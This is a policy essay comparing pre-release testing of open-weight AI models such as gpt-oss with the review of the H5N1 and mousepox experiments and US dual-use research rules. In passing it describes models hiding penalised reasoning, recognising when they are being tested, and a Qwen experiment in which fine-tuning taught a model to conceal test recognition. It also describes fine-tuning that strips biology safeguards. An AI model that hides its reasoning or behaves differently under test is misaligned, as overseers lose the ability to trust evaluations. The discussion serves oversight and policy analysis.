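A different weakness of the comparison with other open models is that its result depends on when it is made. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528 and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI's work was under way, and OpenAI's follow-up found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, the same model would have looked like a larger advance over existing open models.

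If every developer accepts a model that scores up to four points above the best open model available, ten releases could raise open models' scores by 40 points, even though each release passed. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold is meant to provide a fixed ceiling on that risk, so METR's complaint matters, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has moved a ceiling it keeps secret.

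OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival models. This made gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so it hardly biased the result towards release. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rival models might already have been if the same attacker had fine-tuned them.

The baseline has moved since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, which beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. If open models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months, open models that capable should arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. Compared with them, gpt-oss would add very little, and an attacker who fine-tuned one of them would start with a model that already outscored experts on such tests.

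OpenAI's test did not cover self-prediction, hidden messages or test recognition. The company did take one relevant precaution by not rewarding or penalising what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Its earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can still train it with such rewards and penalties.

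### Could an outsider have run the test?

A defender of OpenAI could reply that nobody else could have done this fine-tuning before release. Only OpenAI had the weights, the training software and much of the specialist data. An outside committee could have read a plan, but it could not have found out what the model was capable of.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a committee could have replaced the experiment, but a weaker defence of leaving the experiment to the developer, because the developer decides who gets access. SecureBio tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss before the release. It later had a week with two early versions of GPT-5.5 on which OpenAI had switched off the filtering of biological content. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio chose its own methods for a later model, and OpenAI only made suggestions.

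Those were tests of models that OpenAI had already trained. An outsider who also wanted to do the fine-tuning would need much deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important measures for open releases. An auditor could presumably work on the developer's own machines, so that the weights stayed there, but someone would have to pay a computing bill that could reach seven figures.

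The reply doesn't apply to a small project that fine-tunes an already public model. Before the researcher uploads anything, a reviewer could download the same base model and repeat the training for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

### Making the model harder to retrain

If testing is this hard, a developer might prefer a model that resists retraining. The UK AI Security Institute's other top-ranked measure is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological text and roughly halving the data it used from several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well in biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect.

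O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got a much stronger result in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. In one version, a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last part of the training data and put the harmless ones back. In the strictest version, the researchers removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main dataset. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models' general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

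The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still knew much less about the subject than an unfiltered model. The best defences added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One of these, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, and it failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

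The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly \$100 to \$340 at the chip prices used earlier. Computing is therefore a minor obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main one. They had a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents that, with its accompanying tests, had cost its makers more than \$200,000. Those documents were fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material an attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, which would have saved an attacker the work of collecting them.

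The protection fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against fine-tuning combined with a prompt that supplied the information. They point out that a person who can search for the right paper may not gain much from the model.

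Others have had less success with filtering. Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge can persist in such models and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them.

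### Could a developer filter out self-knowledge?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Self-knowledge and test recognition probably fall in between. A model can read facts about AI evaluations, but it can also infer from the style of a question that it is being tested.

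The closest experiment so far is in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested whether reading about AI makes a model behave better or worse. The researchers used keywords to remove most text about AI systems, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the resulting models did about as well on tests of general capability. A developer could therefore probably remove such text without losing much capability, although the researchers consider their crude filter unsuitable for commercial models. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model trained on data filtered this way is worse at recognising when it is being tested.

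Some evidence suggests that pretraining is the wrong stage at which to intervene. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that after four trillion tokens of pretraining, an open OLMo model gave almost no probability to stock denials like "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings", although the researchers had expected models to pick up such phrases from recent web pages. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens, about 0.016% as much text, then made the denials roughly 200 times more likely. The model learned to speak as an AI from this later training, which anyone with the weights can repeat.

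Test recognition is widespread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models it covers, from four families, distinguish internally between tests and real use. Some self-knowledge may not come from text, since the probe in the altered-sentence experiments beat chance even on an untrained network.

The two weaknesses of *Deep Ignorance* would also be worse here. In biology, the prompt has to contain a relevant piece of science, whereas one sentence can tell a model that it is being tested. In the Qwen experiment, that was enough to make the model mark nearly all harmful requests as tests. An attacker who wants to retrain a biology model needs specialist data that might cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble, while the documents for the first stage of the Qwen training cost only a few hundred dollars.

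## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Two research teams altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. The US government began to weigh the danger of publication only after the teams had finished their experiments and sent the papers to journals. The resulting dispute shaped modern review of risky biology. OpenAI, by contrast, tested gpt-oss for danger while it could still decide not to publish the weights.

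H5N1 rarely infects people, but it kills many of those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. A strain that spread easily between people and stayed as deadly could cause a terrible pandemic. Before the ferret experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could spread easily between mammals.

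### From grant to publication

Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both projects through sub-contracts of a larger influenza award, as *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* explains.

Fouchier had obtained the money four or five years earlier to find out whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air, and the laboratory had to raise its containment level before starting. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, recounts this in an interview in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. The rules the team had to follow were mostly about keeping the virus inside the building. Van der Bruggen thinks people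 had not yet grasped that publishing the results was a separate problem that needed its own rules. NIH had funded a search for this very result, but the Congressional Research Service reports that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

In September 2011 Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta, calling it "very bad news". That autumn Fouchier's paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both.

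On 20 December NIH announced the board's advice that the journals should print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the work. The board could only request this, because it had no legal power over the authors or the journals. Its members defended the recommendation in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had been unanimous, and they called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

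Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had already announced, on 20 January, a 60-day pause on experiments that make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The US agencies that conduct or fund such research said they would observe it too.

The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They included both lead researchers, a member of the US board, and representatives from the institute that had funded the studies and from countries where H5N1 was circulating. The group read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. It concluded that redaction would not work for these papers and preferred that they be published in full, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. It also wanted the pause to continue.

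The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, along with a classified briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild. All 18 voting members favoured publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once his team had clarified some of the science. The US government accepted this advice in April. Both papers came out in 2012, Fouchier's on 22 June. The researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted a year, until January 2013.

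### Why the board split

The board's majority thought the revised papers did not describe a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. Kawaoka's virus had killed no ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's team reported that its virus spread less easily than ordinary seasonal flu and caused milder disease. But the six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the H5N1 it came from. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) includes both readings and does not settle which is right. After months of review, and with the authors there to answer questions, the board still disagreed about what Fouchier's paper had found.

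The board also depended on the researchers for much of its information. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" before the review. The reassuring details came later, from researchers who wanted to publish. Those details may well have been correct, but the board had no independent experiment to check them against.

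Michael Osterholm, who voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's, complained in a letter to NIH that flu researchers with an interest in the outcome had dominated the March meeting. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), NIH rejected the charge, replying that Osterholm had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. Whoever was right, NIH invited suspicion by both funding the research and planning the meeting to review it.

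### Arguments for and against full publication

The main argument for publishing in full was that it would help surveillance. Each of the five genetic changes in Fouchier's virus had already turned up in wild H5N1, though never all in one strain. If laboratories knew the list, they could watch for the combination and perhaps get early warning of a pandemic. Health officials could also use the findings to decide which vaccines to develop and how much to stockpile. The WHO's group and the board's majority found this persuasive. The majority added that countries might cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to withhold useful information.

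The six dissenters doubted that the benefits would come soon. They thought surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. They also thought the virus might evolve differently in nature, so people searching for the published mutations could miss the ones that mattered. Kawaoka, too, thought looking for dangerous traits was more important than looking for particular genetic changes. These points weaken the case for publishing the exact list of mutations, but not the case for announcing that H5N1 could adapt to mammals.

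The main argument against publication was that somebody might use the papers to make a weapon. The board's members had written in January that the potential harm was unusually large, and that full publication could help a person, group or government build a similar virus. Anyone misusing the papers would still have needed considerable skill, and nobody had an accepted way to estimate how likely misuse was. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka thought the board changed its mind partly because the researchers had explained how few mutations the virus needed. The small number of mutations makes the natural threat more pressing, but it also makes the virus easier for somebody else to produce.

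Other critics worried more about an accident, either in the original laboratories or in others that repeated the work. This was a secondary concern in the first review, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, but it grew. In 2014 US government laboratories reported several safety lapses, including the contamination of a milder flu virus with H5N1. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had both signed the board's January article, reported in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the debate had largely moved from misuse to accidents. Redaction may discourage other laboratories from repeating an experiment, but it can't stop a virus escaping from the laboratory that made it, so anyone who mainly feared an escape needed to object before the work began.

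### Why nobody could carry out the redaction

The board still wanted flu scientists and health officials to have the details, and the US government promised to set up a secure way of sharing them, but no such system existed. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check applicants in many countries, send them the material securely and make sure they kept it secret. The people with the best claim to the information worked in surveillance laboratories all over the world, so the details would have had to be shared very widely to be useful.

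The law also made it harder to review or withhold results. Under an international agreement adopted in 2011, countries that supply flu samples are entitled to share in the benefits of research on them. Some of those countries might have supplied fewer samples if they could not see the results. US export rules exempt basic research only if the government does not review it for security reasons before publication. If an agency made such a review a condition of funding, the work would come under export control, and foreign scientists in the same laboratory might need licences to take part.

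Redaction might not have hidden much. The WHO's experts noted that both teams had used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. Fouchier had already described the results in Malta. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) adds that a late and public argument about secrecy draws attention to the information and shows potential attackers which approach experts fear most.

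The journals had postponed publication voluntarily. Before the WHO meeting, *Science* editor Bruce Alberts was prepared to print everything unless somebody made progress on getting the details to scientists, according to KFF's *Two-Day WHO Meeting On Bird Flu To Release Statement*. *Nature* commissioned its own risk assessment, which favoured full publication, and its editors decided not to consider redacting key details of any paper in future.

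The US board still thought redaction could be right in other cases. When it reversed its advice, it said that Fouchier's paper should not include anything that would help somebody make a virus both deadly and transmissible. It also urged the government to build the missing system for controlled access, warning that results that should not circulate freely would probably arrive very soon. The WHO's group also thought the world might need such a system one day, but it could not see how to create one in time.

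### A licence to export a manuscript

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for the purpose. They turned to export controls, which were meant to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, so sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, counted as an export. EU rules exempted basic research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption. But van der Bruggen points out that Fouchier had on other occasions said the work was aimed at preventing bird flu or finding vaccines, which made it sound applied.

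Fouchier first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said this could lead to up to six years in prison and a fine of \$102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Fouchier then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle, and in September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to impose it. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence, which in the court's view left nothing to decide. After three years, the courts had still not settled whether the experiment was basic research or whether a government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen reported that most people assumed the old rule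 still applied.

Unlike the US board, the Dutch government could threaten a penalty under export law, but that law did not fit the problem well. Fouchier's team would formally have needed no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though readers abroad could have opened the paper online within minutes. It was also unclear whether scientists needed a licence for a conference talk or an email. And the law applied only when the manuscript was about to leave the country, months after the team had created the virus.

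The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult at any point in a project. The government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the academy, objected that those offices were not independent and that dual-use research raises questions beyond exports.

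### The mousepox experiment of 2001

Researchers in both flu projects wanted to learn whether H5N1 could become transmissible, so anybody who read the proposals with misuse in mind could have foreseen the problem. That was not true of an Australian experiment published a decade earlier. Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues were looking for a way to control mouse populations when they altered mousepox, a virus that infects mice. The altered virus killed even mice vaccinated against the original. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers worried that a similar change might make the smallpox vaccine ineffective.

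A safety committee at the researchers' institution and a government committee on genetic modification had both approved the proposal. The researchers had told the committees that the altered virus might be lethal but that this was unlikely, because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant to mousepox. Jackson recalled that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*.

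The lethal result was a surprise, although the paperwork had included the possibility. Another group at the same institution later argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Jackson also noted that earlier papers had described a similar effect in a related virus. A reviewer who asked only about the project's purpose would have read about pest control and approved it, but asking what it might produce by accident, and how bad that would be, would have given them a reasonable chance of pausing before approval.

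The researchers decided to publish after consulting colleagues, smallpox experts and the Australian government, which found no breach of the treaty banning biological weapons and raised no objection. Jackson said they wanted to warn other scientists to be careful. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which encouraged work on drugs. Others thought it endangered the public and should never have been published.

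### What late review could still change

By the time the flu manuscripts reached the US board, both teams had made the viruses and other scientists had heard the main result. The board could affect only how many more people learned the details, and how soon. A reviewer at the funding stage could have asked for a safer way to answer the same question, a plan for sharing the results, or a different project. The board itself said that researchers and funders should identify such problems early rather than when a manuscript is ready. A US policy issued in March 2012 called for earlier review. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, finds that the policy would have covered the H5N1 work had it been in force when the teams applied for funding.

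The mousepox experiment shows why a single early review isn't enough. Van der Bruggen and the Dutch academy wanted researchers to think about misuse when they applied for funding and throughout the project, because results and circumstances change. The test-marking Qwen model is a small example from AI, since its reasoning about concealment was unplanned.

Reviewers also had more power over the flu research than they would have over a fine-tuning project, because the altered viruses were physical. The WHO's group could ask that the viruses stay in their secure laboratories, and US inspectors could visit the American laboratory. An altered model is a file that anyone can copy before a committee has met.

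Because few laboratories could do the flu work, a pause signed by 39 researchers covered much of the field, and it held for a year. A similar pause on fine-tuning would require a very large number of people to hold back. Readers of Fouchier's paper also needed expertise and a laboratory to make the virus, whereas a finished adapter is ready to run.

NIH also had influence because it had funded both studies. It could ask the authors for revised manuscripts and stop funding such work during the pause. Epstein notes that the later policies still cover only government-funded research. This already leaves a gap in biology, where government pays for less than half of life science, according to *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (2025). The gap would be wider for fine-tuning experiments, which many researchers could pay for themselves.

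Withholding details might be easier in AI. Surveillance laboratories in dozens of countries had a claim to the details of the flu mutations and needed them quickly. A dataset that teaches a model to hide that it recognizes tests would mainly interest a much smaller group of auditors and safety researchers, and a developer could probably share it with them under an agreement. But the WHO's other objection would still apply wherever the training method is standard.

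## US rules for risky life-sciences research, 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, the day the US biosecurity board met to reconsider the bird flu papers, the US government announced a policy for identifying such research when it was proposed or under way. The government has rewritten the rules several times since, and the latest version, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for some of this research. Anyone who wants a similar review for AI research can study more than fourteen years of practice, although the government has published little about how it went.

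### Fifteen agents and seven effects

Under the 2012 policy, federal agencies had to review every study they funded, or were considering funding, on 15 pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use. Akst's *Risky Research Review* reported that H5N1 was one of them. A study counted as "dual use research of concern" only if it seemed likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent deadlier, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. The agency could then require a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

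A second policy, of September 2014, gave institutions part of the job. Any institution that had federal life-sciences money and worked on the 15 agents had to set up an "institutional review entity", a committee that identifies such projects and oversees the plans for making them safer. Many already had a biosafety committee, and they could give it this task too, as GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

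A pair of lists is easy to apply because a researcher knows whether the lab has plague bacteria. But the lists cover only the agents that the policy's drafters thought of. No coronavirus was among the 15 agents, and neither was mousepox, so the Australian experiment of 2001 would have escaped this review.

### The pause of 2014 and the framework of 2017

In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying the projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

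The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published a framework for deciding which of these projects to fund. The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning germs that somebody has made more transmissible or more virulent and that could probably spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. If NIH wanted to fund a project likely to create or use such a germ, it had to refer the project to an HHS panel. No other department set up such a process.

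By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects to the review panel. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents on the dual-use list. The panel therefore reviewed only a tiny part of the government's work on dangerous pathogens, though the criteria for referral differ from those for the dual-use list, so these figures don't mean it should have reviewed hundreds of cases.

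The count of four may be low because very few researchers wanted to do this kind of work, or because applicants changed their plans before review. When NIH's infectious-disease institute thinks a proposal needs HHS review, the applicant can remove the experiment in question instead. Such changes would be an effect of the framework, but HHS has not published how many proposals researchers withdrew or altered in this way.

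NIH may also have read the definition too narrowly. The best-known dispute concerns a project NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a non-profit, the EcoHealth Alliance. Researchers took spike proteins, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into the bat virus WIV1. The modified virus could infect human cells. Some critics thought both the pause and the later framework should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced anything. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither set of criteria.

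Reviewers of fine-tuning experiments would soon have the same argument. The original Qwen model described many exam questions as test-like, and Donnelly and colleagues trained it to stop doing so. Whether they enhanced a dangerous ability or merely changed how the model expressed an existing one depends on how the rule is worded and who interprets it.

### A replacement that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework into one policy with two categories of research. The first was dual-use research of concern, with a much longer list of agents. The second was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which needed approval from the institution, the funding agency and, where there was one, the agency's parent department. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave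 the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn so little about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump directed officials by executive order to revise or replace it, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Research institutions had already written plans and procedures for the policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) points out. The replacement took more than fourteen months.

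NIH first asked grant holders to look for dangerous gain-of-function research in their own projects. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end support for some foreign projects and suspend the rest. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, took these figures from press reports, including one in *Science*, and from its own count of the tuberculosis awards.

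According to the group, which is hardly neutral, NIH had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards because the work might make the bacterium resistant to treatment or harder to detect. Most of the suspended studies used standard methods to find the genes that help the bacterium survive drugs or the immune system. Drug-resistant tuberculosis is already common in patients, and scientists usually have to work with resistant bacteria to learn which genes cause the resistance.

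NIH staff had tried to make this kind of distinction. They left some projects off their list of those that might fall under the order because they judged them not dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, put them back. Treatment Action Group, citing the *Washington Post*, says these included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe. NIH doesn't dispute the sequence of events. In a statement that OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces, NIH said the staff had been asked for every project that could *potentially* qualify and had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did.

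A temporary pause on all work that might qualify is defensible if someone sorts the list quickly, but here the sorting took over a year. NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued with the new policy in July 2026, left all the flagged work on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements.

### How a proposal goes through the 2026 policy

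The full text is in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bars federal funds for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful (this includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life);
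- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- bringing back an agent that had died out or that people had eradicated.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or a serious loss of trade.

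These outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects from 2012. The main change is that the definition is no longer limited to a list of agents. It now covers any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials, so it would cover both the mousepox and the Wuhan experiments. A project that *could* lead to one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. An agency may still fund it, but only after following this procedure.

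1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official whom the institution has designated for this purpose certifies that the application is truthful.
2. If the project may qualify, the researcher takes it to the institutional review entity. This committee must have at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
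3. The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that applicants have missed. If it is considering a potentially dangerous project, it asks the researcher and the committee for a full assessment and a plan. The plan has to change the experiments so that nothing prohibited happens, and extra safeguards alone will not do.
4. A single federal board reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. It can take 30 days in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security. The agency then makes the decision.
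5. Once the work is under way, the committee checks it at least once a year. If the research turns out to meet the prohibited definition, the researcher must stop immediately and tell the committee, the institution's official and the agency within 24 hours.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses.

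Each year, the board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that a project does not qualify. At the full rate, a researcher who files three false attestations has a $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, chance of having at least one audited. The policy sets no minimum rate, so the chance could be lower.

A project "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Jackson's mousepox proposal might well have passed again under this procedure, because his team had told its committees that a lethal virus was possible but unlikely. Once the vaccinated mice died, however, the team would now have had to stop and report within a day. The policy also penalises researchers for failing to *recognise* an unexpected result, which gives them a reason to avoid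 borderline work.

Ninety days adds little to a virology project that takes years, but it is more than 200 times as long as the ten-hour training pass in the Qwen experiment.

Most of this procedure probably isn't running yet. Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the board and until 17 November to publish guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their committees. On 16 November, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) still described implementation as ongoing. No agency guidance had been found by early December, though some may exist.

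### Research done only on a computer

The policy has a separate rule for *in silico* (computer-based) research. If a scientist designs a virus on a computer and then proposes to make it, the usual definitions apply. But purely computational work, including building software that designs new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". Entities of concern are countries, institutions and people that US officials regard as security risks. The officials were supposed to publish a list by 17 November.

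Under the policy, a university could use federal money to train a model that designs viruses, as long as nobody made the viruses with federal money and no entity of concern took part. The university could presumably also publish the model's weights, and people in a country of concern could download them. It isn't clear whether downloading the weights would "involve" those people, because the policy doesn't define the word.

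The US government chose not to cover software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. Its biosecurity board had already discussed it in 2022, while drafting new recommendations, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2022). The main argument for leaving such software out is that a design can't infect anybody. Somebody has to turn it into physical DNA and test whether it works, and many designs will fail. The government can therefore check orders for DNA instead.

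On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers who check both the customer and the sequence. The duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers of design software. The Congressional Research Service notes a warning from the US standards agency, NIST, that current screening may miss new sequences designed by AI. The purchasing rule also doesn't bind buyers without federal funding. Earlier, in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others had asked Congress to make screening mandatory.

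The argument for exempting computational work is much weaker for language models that hide messages or recognise tests. A virus design is harmless until somebody carries out a difficult physical step, which usually requires a supplier. A fine-tuned model needs no further step after training, so once a reviewer allows the training, the only later checkpoint is the release of the weights.

Training a language model to recognise tests is not life-sciences research, so the policy does not cover such experiments. Fine-tuning Evo 2, the open DNA model, on the human viruses that its developers left out of its training data would be closer to the policy's subject, but the policy would still not prohibit it unless an entity of concern were involved.

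The White House science office will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as a new oversight body, but this seems to overstate its role, since the policy gives it no deadline, named members or power to stop anything.

### Evidence of harm and benefit

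There is no good evidence that any of these reviews has prevented an accident, an outbreak or an attack. GAO looked for published evidence on the outcomes of this research and found 11 relevant articles and books, seven of which were commentaries. It also read government and policy reports and interviewed eight experts. Nearly everyone agreed that the research was risky, but neither the publications nor seven of the eight experts identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely resulted from it.

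The exception was Covid-19. One expert told GAO that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another thought a laboratory accident was possible but that a natural origin was plausible too. In 2024, the majority on a House of Representatives committee concluded that a laboratory or research accident had probably caused the pandemic, while the minority held that both explanations remained plausible. If an accident did cause the pandemic, the US system either failed to prevent it or had no jurisdiction over it.

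Review could be useful despite the lack of evidence. Suppose that a risky project has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting an outbreak, and that the 2017 panel had stopped all four of its projects, each of which would have run for three years. Its chance of preventing an outbreak would have been about 1.2%. That could be worthwhile if the outbreak might kill millions, but the record wouldn't show the benefit. Minor accidents happen more often, so data on them would be a better guide. But institutions report only some of them to NIH or other agencies, and the Congressional Research Service found no single place that collects all the reports.

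The benefits of the research are almost as hard to measure. Seven of GAO's eight experts thought that it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The ferret experiments are typical. According to five of GAO's sources, they showed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals, but according to another, from 2023, such bird flu studies have not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug. Both can be true, and counting only direct products would put the value of most basic research close to zero.

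The 2014 pause delayed work at as many as 14 institutions for up to three years, and the 2025 suspensions held up more than 40 awards for at least a year. Nobody seems to have estimated what the scientists would have found in that time. The American Society for Microbiology protested in a letter that the suspensions were hampering development of treatments and diagnostics.

Reviewers can change a project without stopping it. Three of the four projects that reached the HHS panel went ahead in a modified form. For two of the four, the panel concluded that no safer method could answer the same question, and recommended changes that would raise the benefits and lower the risks. This evidence is modest, but it is the best argument in the record for having someone other than the researchers read the plan. It also suggests that a review can be useful when the reviewers know enough to suggest a better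 experiment.

### Private laboratories

The dual-use and gain-of-function policies have always applied through federal funding, so a company that pays for its own experiments can ignore most of these rules. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

The 2026 policy goes further than earlier ones by requiring any institution that takes federal life-sciences money to assess all its life-sciences research against the definitions and to report each year any risky work that somebody else has paid for. The institution doesn't have to stop that work. The policy only strongly encourages companies with no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they apply for a grant or contract.

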